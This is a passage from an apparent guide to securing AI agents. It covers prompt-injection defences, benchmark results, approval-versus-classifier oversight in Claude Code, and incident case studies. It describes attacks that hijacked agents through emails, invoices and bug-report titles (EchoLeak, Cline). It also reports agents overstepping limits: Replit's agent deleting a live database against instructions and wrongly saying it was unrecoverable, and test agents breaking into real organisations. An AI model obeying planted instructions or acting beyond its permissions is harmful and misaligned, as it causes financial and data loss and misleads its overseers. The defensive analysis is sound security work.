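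CaMeL checks its rules one call at a time, so an agent may do a lot of work before a rule blocks its last step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before it runs. They translate the program into a finite set of states and use a model checker, software that examines every path through those states, to look for violations. One of their rules is

**AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))**

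AG means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. The rule rejects any program that could make a payment whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model uses it to repair the program. The method can also enforce an order of events, such as an approval before a payment. It approximates loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

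### What CaMeL leaves open

If the labels and rules are correct, what the agent reads can only change the values the program uses, and can't add a tool call. This holds however persuasive the attacker is, which no amount of training can guarantee. The protection assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it fails if a clerk pastes a hostile email into the request.

A changed value can still do harm within a permitted action. A hostile invoice could quote the number and amount of another open order, and the company would pay a genuine supplier for goods that had not arrived. The summary the clerk reads at the end can also be false, because a rule about where data came from doesn't check whether a sentence is true.

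A harder limit applies to work that nobody can plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model has to plan tasks that it isn't allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen by writing one plan in advance, with branches for what may appear on it. The invoice program could have a branch that asks staff about a missing order number, but it probably wouldn't have one for a supplier who explains that a single invoice covers three orders and a refund.

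The same rigidity may reduce overreach. The privileged model never reads the notice about the lapsing subscription, so the notice can't prompt it to plan a renewal. The published tests of CaMeL described below don't measure this benefit, only attacks and completed tasks.

Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. DeepMind lists this as a limitation, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

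### Labels without a fixed plan

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Information-flow control*, keeps the labels but lets the model choose its actions as it goes. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. Anything based on several pieces takes the most restrictive combination of their labels.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has asked about them. After the agent has read both emails, the people who may read its reply are

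**{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}**

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own. Nobody attacked it, so the labels also prevent one kind of overreach.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) traces an attack through the same system. A public bug report contains instructions for a coding agent to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The model may follow these instructions and read the file, but everything in its context then counts as private. The comment tool accepts only public material, so the software blocks the post.

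Once an untrusted email is in the context, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted too. If the payment tool is blocked in untrusted contexts, an invoice agent that reads one email directly can't make any more payments without a person's approval. By default, FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text behind variables, as in Willison's design. FIDES also treats a tool as trusted and public if its developer forgot to label it, which can leave a gap that nobody notices.

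### Passing short hints between two agents

Fixing a software bug involves reading code, running it, seeing what fails and trying something else. This is hard to do with a plan written in advance or a model that can't see the bug report. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) keep this step-by-step way of working but limit how much untrusted text can influence it.

The Explore Agent reads everything but can't carry out any actions. That is the job of the Safe Agent, which can't read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in one of the tests. A detector checks each hint for planted instructions before the Safe Agent sees it.

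Let T be the trusted text, U the untrusted text, I the Safe Agent's history, and π the way the model chooses its next action. The ideal hint H would make the Safe Agent act almost as if it had read everything:

**minimise D(π(T, H, I), π(T, U, I)), with length(H) ≤ b**

D measures how much two actions differ, and b is the limit on the hint's length. Hu and colleagues prompt the Explore Agent to send whatever the Safe Agent is missing, instead of calculating this minimum. Because the Safe Agent already has most of the context, the missing part is often short, such as the name of the function to look at.

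The design's security depends on the observation that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to be long, so a short hint has little room for a persuasive one. When Hu and colleagues varied the limit on hint length from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks succeed. The evidence for the exact trade-off is thin because they measured completed work on only 20 bugs. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the two agents cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

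They also tested the system against an attacker who knew its design. They optimised hostile hints against the Safe Agent, then planted text in bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints word for word. In a separate test, the Explore Agent copied every hint. In tests on whole tasks, the detector and the Safe Agent's caution stopped most of the attacks, but 11 of 232 (4.7 percent) succeeded.

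Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, and no attack succeeded, so the failures look random. But at a success rate of 4.7 percent per try, an attacker making 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about half the time. Hu and colleagues also didn't test an attack that adapts over a series of hints, because they considered it too expensive.

For the invoice agent, a limit on length would help less. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so a hint falsely saying that a supplier has moved to a new account fits easily into 100 characters. The limit would leave little room for a long argument, but the payment system would still have to check the account.

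### Attack success and completed work

AgentDojo, the most common test for these designs, simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email and a calendar. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals and plants hostile text in the tools' output. The agent's tool calls change the simulated data, so a program can check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

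AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed text written to look like a message from the user. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) added an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrites the text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. They ran a total of 389 attack cases and 57 ordinary tasks across all the environments except the office.

Each cell below gives the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, then the higher of the two attack success rates. Progent writes a policy for each task. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls and has a language model judge any departures from that plan.

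| Model | Undefended | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 58.6% | 63.2% / 8.2% | 49.1% / 6.4% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 50.4% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 66.7% / 9.0% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% / 22.6% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 59.6% / 2.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.8% | 50.9% / 1.0% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 45.6% / 1.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

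Whether CaMeL is worth using depends heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it prevented about 50 of every 100 attacks and lost 35 of every 100 tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it prevented one attack and lost about 30 tasks. A more persistent attacker would presumably do better against an undefended Haiku, since the attacker had only six rounds. Adapting the attacks made almost no difference against CaMeL, as expected of a design that doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording.

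PIGuard, a filter that detects and removes suspicious sentences, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the adaptive ones succeeded. In one of these, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. The attacker had added a notice, worded as an ordinary part of the bill, that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard left it in, and the agent paid the attacker. By contrast, no attack in the banking environment succeeded against CaMeL with any of the five models.

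Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on the benchmarks AgentDojo, SWE-bench and DecodingTrust-Agent. They planted instructions in the bug reports of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and used 60 sales and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent. Each table cell again shows completed tasks, then attack success.

| Test and model | Undefended | Stricter separation | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
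| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% / 41.5% | 30.9% / 0.0% (CaMeL) | 62.9% / 0.1% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% / 97.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% (two models, no hints) | 62.5% / 0.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% / 10.0% | – | 95.0% / 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% / 26.7% | – | 93.3% / 3.3% |

These attacks were all fixed in advance, so the 4.7 percent from the adaptive test is a better guide than the zero for SWE-bench. The comparison is also slightly unfair to CaMeL, because Hu and colleagues gave it 3 attempts per plan instead of its default 10. They report that this lowered its completion rate from about 35 to 30.9 percent. Twin Agent still completed twice as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, a far larger gap than the difference in retries explains.

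There seem to be no published results for any of these designs with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Those models would probably complete more tasks under CaMeL than the models already tested, and fewer attacks on them would succeed without it.

### The tasks that lose most

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. In a fully specified task, the user gives every detail, such as a new home address. In a second kind, the user names the action but leaves details to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". In the most open kind, the user also leaves the choice of action to the document, as with a to-do list.

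CaMeL's losses roughly follow this order. In the Slack environment, where no task is fully specified, Claude Haiku 4.5's task completion rate fell from 95.2 to 23.8 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 95.2 to 19.0 percent. In the travel environment, where 13 of 20 tasks are fully specified, Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini did no worse with CaMeL than without it. Slack was also the only environment in which Twin Agent did worse than the undefended agent, completing 66.7 percent of tasks compared with 90.5 percent.

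GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this pattern, since its score on the travel tasks fell from 65 to 10 percent, probably because it wrote poor programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that losses of this kind will shrink as models get better at planning and coding, and the newer models' travel results support that.

Better programming won't remove the remaining drawback. If the account number for a bill appears only in the bill, a rule that stops a forged bill also stops a genuine one. This is the same ambiguity that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described. The invoice agent has less of this problem than a household assistant because the company already has its suppliers' account numbers. A team considering CaMeL could check whether a trusted record exists for each sensitive detail in its agent's tasks.

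Results on more open-ended work are much worse. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of coding, shopping and everyday errands, CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model tested, according to the benchmark's developers. Missing rules may partly explain the zero, since CaMeL needs extensive rules for each environment, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests. Progent had reduced task completion only slightly on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7 to 6.7 percent.

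ROPE, a lighter design, blocks a call only if a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, came from untrusted content. GPT-4o-mini with ROPE still completed 43.3 percent of the AgentDyn tasks, and at most 2.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Some of the researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. But tracking only the few details that can cause serious harm seems sensible.

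### Use in products

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found none that labelled data by trust level. They attribute this to the mental effort it would take users to reason about where each piece of data came from.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May. It also worked with GitHub to support FIDES in Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and to label data from GitHub's connector. Both versions are marked experimental, and the Copilot version covers only some tools. Developers set most of these labels in the tools, which may avoid the problem that Wang and colleagues describe.

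Google has adopted part of the idea in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, partly inspired by Willison's design and CaMeL, that approves or rejects each action the browser agent proposes. This model receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. But the model that plans the actions still reads the page, so an attacker can steer the plan and succeed if the resulting action looks like something the user wanted. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, using a check that is not exposed to untrusted web content.

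A company whose agent follows the same procedure every time doesn't have to wait for these products. Its programmers could write the invoice program once, test it, and use a language model only to extract the order number and amount from each email. The agent could no longer handle unusual invoices, so those would go to a clerk, but the company would get CaMeL's main protection without relying on a model to write a correct plan each time.

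## Deciding which actions a person must approve

A company that cuts an agent's access still has to decide how much the agent may do without asking. Two invoice agents could have the same payment tool and the same daily cap, but one pays immediately while the other waits for a clerk to approve each payment. The second has less autonomy, meaning freedom to act without a person's approval. A company can limit autonomy without removing any tools, and the main drawback is the staff time and attention this takes.

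### From asking every time to never asking

Claude Code's permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation, range from asking the user about most actions to asking about almost none. Manual mode asks before most file edits, commands and network requests. In plan mode, the agent researches the job and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit files until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Bypass mode runs nearly everything without asking, and Anthropic tells people to use it only inside an isolated environment such as a virtual machine.

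For the invoice agent, the choices would look like this:

| Setting | What a person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Each lookup, email and payment | The clerk stops reading the requests |
| Approve a plan | The list of invoices to pay, before the agent starts | The agent may find something the plan didn't cover |
| Approve only consequential actions | Payments above a set amount, or anything that creates a contract | A harmful action may not be on the list |
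| Action classifier | Little, unless the classifier keeps blocking the agent | The classifier makes mistakes |
| Run freely in a sandbox | Nothing until the work is finished | It suits only work that can't touch real money or records |

Claude Code users can combine auto mode with rules that make the agent ask before running certain commands, or that block a command in every mode. A rule is safer than telling the agent "don't push this code yet". Auto mode's classifier enforces such an instruction, but it relies on rereading the conversation each time, so it loses the instruction if the software has shortened the conversation to save space.

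In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 agent products asked people for approval while the agent worked. Anthropic has since moved away from such approvals by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions, first on its individual and team plans in August and later on its other plans.

### Approval fatigue

People who face too many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts.

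That figure alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, approved 99.1 percent of the requests it judged.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, so they evidently read some requests. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

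*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference too small to be reliable. Developers usually stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 percent gave this reason). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

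Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't (70 versus 43 percent). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Awareness training probably won't fix this lack of close review.

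Some prompts also give the user too little information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information the user needed. Prompts often show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a short command may start a script whose contents the user never sees.

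### A study of 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

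The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, and subtraction gives the remaining cells.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

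In this setting, a person checking after the classifier would have added almost nothing. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5 percent.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were more often those who clicked quickly. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers did poorly, because they missed about 83 percent even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected any to be dangerous.

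Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the classifier, and published these numbers to justify a change it was about to make. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by approving a bad command, which probably made them less careful than an engineer with access to a live database, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Even so, these objections probably don't explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 percent. The study is good evidence against relying on routine approval of technical commands, but much weaker evidence about an expert reviewing one important change.

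Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These percentages fit the study's result, but they can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because they cover only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing.

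### What the classifier sees and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains the design. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, because the user can inspect and undo the edits. The classifier judges most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, it may have looked the job up or guessed, and the classifier can't distinguish the two.

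Review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons at length before deciding.

| Anthropic's tests in March 2026 | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 from real use | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

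The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000, but it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. A company with little tolerance for harm might prefer the first stage's error rates and accept the extra blocks.

When an action is blocked, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the work. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

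### Why the miss rates differ

The classifier missed 17 percent of overreaching actions in March and 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the August study. Part of the difference could be chance, because the March figure comes from only 52 cases and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent.

The study's commands also differed in kind from the 52 real actions. They were clearly dangerous and had been inserted into someone else's session, so they probably had little to do with what the user had asked for. The real actions came from agents that went too far while trying to finish a task. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Whether a user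 has agreed to an action is much harder to judge than whether a command is destructive.

Anthropic also changed the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. The classifier now gets more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, these changes lowered the miss rate from 12 to 7 percent.

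The March figure is the better guide for estimating M, the number of overreaching actions in the formula for expected harm, because it comes from real overreach, despite its age and small sample. Going by that figure, a team that now runs its agents with no review could use review to prevent about five in six of the harmful actions they would otherwise take. Trębacz and colleagues report a somewhat better result for OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which stopped 90.3 percent of overreaching actions, but in synthetic cases.

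A team whose members read every request carefully might lose protection by switching to auto mode, which Anthropic said in March is arguably a step backward for such people. Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Yan (2026) notes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that outside researchers have found gaps in classifiers of this kind. Anthropic calls its own classifier a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

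### When the requests are easier to read

People scored better in Yan's own experiment, which ran in August 2026 and had no company sponsor. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Each approval request described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved.

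| Method | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passes on the doubtful ones | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Plain wording probably helped, but the two studies aren't closely comparable. Yan's sessions were short, and with 7 bad requests out of 18, participants had reason to stay alert. The stakes were also lower. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some may simply have wanted the call.

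Cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 did not help people catch more overreaching actions, so reducing requests isn't enough by itself. The model had flagged all seven of these actions, but participants still approved them 46 percent of the time. If a classifier refers every doubtful action to a person, the person may approve many that should have been blocked. Claude Code avoids some of these approvals by blocking the action first and letting the agent look for another route.

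The standing rules did worst. Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two thirds of the overreaching actions those rules referred to them. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A clerk who has to decide each time will sometimes say yes, so if the invoice agent has no reason to sign contracts, its owners should forbid it from signing them.

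### What fewer prompts do for usefulness

A sandbox and an automated reviewer can reduce how often an agent interrupts people for approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox and needed no review, which shows how limits on access can make it safer to grant autonomy. The other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

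Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Asking fewer questions leads almost directly to longer uninterrupted work, so there is little doubt about the cause. But the longer intervals don't show how much of the extra work was useful.

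Anthropic also says that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25 percent more pull requests. It attributes this to the reduced overhead, but the figure can't establish that. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people or companies who chose it were probably already more enthusiastic about agents and may have had work better suited to them. Pull requests also range from a one-line correction to a month's work, so a higher count may not mean that more work was done.

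More code also means more to review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 percent of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Some of the time people save by approving fewer actions may go into reviewing results, or the review may get worse.

A company could measure the effect by turning auto mode on for a randomly chosen half of its teams. After a month or two, it would compare how much work each half had finished, counting only changes that nobody had to reverse. Until someone publishes a test like that, 25 percent is best treated as an optimistic guess.

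### How much freedom users grant

Users who tire of prompts may turn them off, whatever a company's policy is. In the August figures, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these people, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no review, rather than careful approval of each action.

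Users also grant more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of the agent's work before it stops), compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions.

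Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but more interruptions don't show that people are stopping dangerous actions, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A person who is watching also can't stop an action that finishes in a second, such as sending a payment.

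In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more freedom were not more likely to use other safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 percent of whom let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes. A company that removes approvals needs records of its agents' actions more than before, because it will often learn of a mistake only afterwards.

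### Choosing which decisions to give a person

A request for approval is worth making if it prevents more harm than it costs. Let r be the chance that the action is harmful, c the chance that the reviewer notices, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and t the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. The company should ask when

**r·c·L > t**

Suppose one in 10,000 of the invoice agent's routine payments is wrong, a wrong payment costs $4,000, and a clerk notices 14 percent of bad requests. Each review then prevents about 6 cents of loss on average. Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per request, which costs 10 cents at $45 an hour, so requiring approval for routine payments costs more than it saves. Now suppose the agent can also propose contract renewals, one in ten of which would be a $5,000 mistake, and a manager who spends five minutes on each catches 60 percent of the mistakes.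 Each of these reviews costs about $4 and prevents $300 of loss on average.

The routine requests also lower c for everything else. If the fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study is mostly due to fatigue, a person who has already answered 50 pointless prompts provides about 70 percent less protection on the one that matters. Human attention is therefore most useful on a few high-stakes decisions that the person can understand.

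Irreversible actions may be rare. In a February analysis of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. At that rate, a person asked to approve only irreversible actions would get 8 requests per 1,000 actions. However, half of the calls analyzed came from software work, and an agent that spends its day paying invoices would take irreversible actions far more often. Its owners would have to narrow the list of actions that need approval, for instance to payments above a certain size.

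Several auto mode users Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when the agent works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the classifier approve messages to other people. Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code.

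The request must also give the reviewer enough information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action with little scrutiny, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. For an unusual payment, the clerk should see the supplier, the amount, the purchase order and the date the bank account last changed. The payment system should take these details from the company's records, so that an agent fooled by an email can't mislead the clerk about them.

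A company can test its own reviewers with the method from Anthropic's study. It occasionally shows them a request they should refuse, makes sure that approving it has no effect, and counts how often they refuse. If reviewers approve most of these requests, the company should plan its other limits as though the approval step did not exist.

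## What real incidents show about each route

A company that can't count on its reviewers depends on the model and the limits around it. Tests measure both under conditions someone designed. Incidents also reveal limits that people forgot, set wrongly or only believed were in place.

### How to read an incident

Four questions get most of the useful information out of an account:

1. **Was there an attacker?** If someone planted hostile text, the loss belongs to the attack term of expected harm, N·p·L. If nobody did, it belongs to the overreach term, M·D.
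2. **What could the agent reach?** The answer should cover everything it could in fact get to, including through other services, and not just what its owners intended.
3. **What harm was completed?** Headlines often describe what could have happened.
4. **Which single change, on either route, would have prevented or reduced the harm?**

Hindsight favors narrowing what an agent can do, because after almost any incident someone can name a permission whose removal would certainly have stopped it, while better training would only have made it less likely. To judge fairly, we also have to consider whether the change would have blocked work the agent was there to do, and whether a sensible team could have chosen it beforehand. A rule against giving a command line to an agent that strangers can trigger passes both tests.

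The table applies the questions to nine cases. In the four cybersecurity tests at the bottom, the agents' task was to break into a practice target. Nobody told them to attack the real organisations they reached, so these cases count as overreach.

| Case | Attacker? | Limit that was missing or failed | Harm completed | Most useful single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | Researchers' demonstration | A way to send data out stayed open | None known | Close it |
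| Cline's bug-sorting agent, February 2026 | Yes | Strangers could trigger an agent that had a command line | About 4,000 downloads of an altered program | Remove the command line |
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | No | The agent could change live data | Database deleted, later restored | Give it a separate test database |
| PocketOS's coding agent, April 2026 | No | A working key lay in files the agent could read | Database and backups deleted | Keep such keys out of its files |
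| Meta's internal agent, March 2026 | No | Nobody checked a change made on its advice | Staff could see restricted data for about two hours | Require a second approval for wider access |
| OpenAI's test, July 2026 | No | A service inside the sandbox could reach the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face, some private data taken | Cut that service's internet connection |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July and September 2026 | No | Testers left the internet open by mistake | Break-ins at several organisations | Check the connection before starting |
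| Meta's test, disclosed August 2026 | No | The same mistake | Break-in at one company | The same check |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026 | No | Testers allowed access to the whole internet | None known | Allow downloads from listed sites only |

### EchoLeak and Cline

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's work email and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack in which a single crafted email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical (SecurityWeek, *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*), and by June the fix had reached users (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft said that no attacker had accessed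 user data (Windows Central, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*).

Microsoft had safeguards on both routes, and the researchers got past both. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email evaded a classifier built to detect injections and a control that removes links from Copilot's answers. Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Two of them, reading outside email and reading private files, are most of what people buy it for. The third, contacting outside addresses, was the easiest to give up, so the best single change was to stop Copilot's answers from doing it at all, instead of trying to pick out the bad links. A better classifier would have made the email harder to write, but an attacker could presumably have practised on their own Copilot account, where failed attempts had no consequences.

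The 2026 case involved Cline, a coding agent whose command-line version developers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline's makers also ran an agent that sorted bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that this agent could run commands and edit files, and that any GitHub user could trigger it by opening a report. On February 9, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to take over the agent through a report's title. In a note listed by the AI Incident Database, he says he tested it on a copy of Cline's repository, not the original. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown person used the same flaw against Cline itself and published an altered version of the program.

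The altered version, which was available for about eight hours, installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The number of machines was probably lower, since automated systems also download packages and one machine may download a package several times. Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem*, points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the attacker delivered no malicious code. Cline's users were lucky, because the same access would have let the attacker add a program that steals passwords.

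An agent that sorts bug reports has to read them and attach labels, but it does not need a command line. Without one, the attacker could have done little more than get a report mislabelled. Keeping the credential for publishing new versions away from any process that a stranger's text can influence would also have worked. A more robust model would have helped less, because an attacker can easily open many bug reports. Suppose each try had only a 0.2 percent chance of success, the lowest rate Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5. An attacker who made 500 independent tries would still have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, although somebody would probably notice that many strange bug reports.

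### Deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, spent part of July 2025 building an application with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his public account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives, and told him he could not restore it, but he did.

Lemkin's order was only text in a conversation, and nothing outside the model stopped its commands from reaching live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That change works whatever the agent does, and it adds very little work for programmers, since many teams already keep the two apart.

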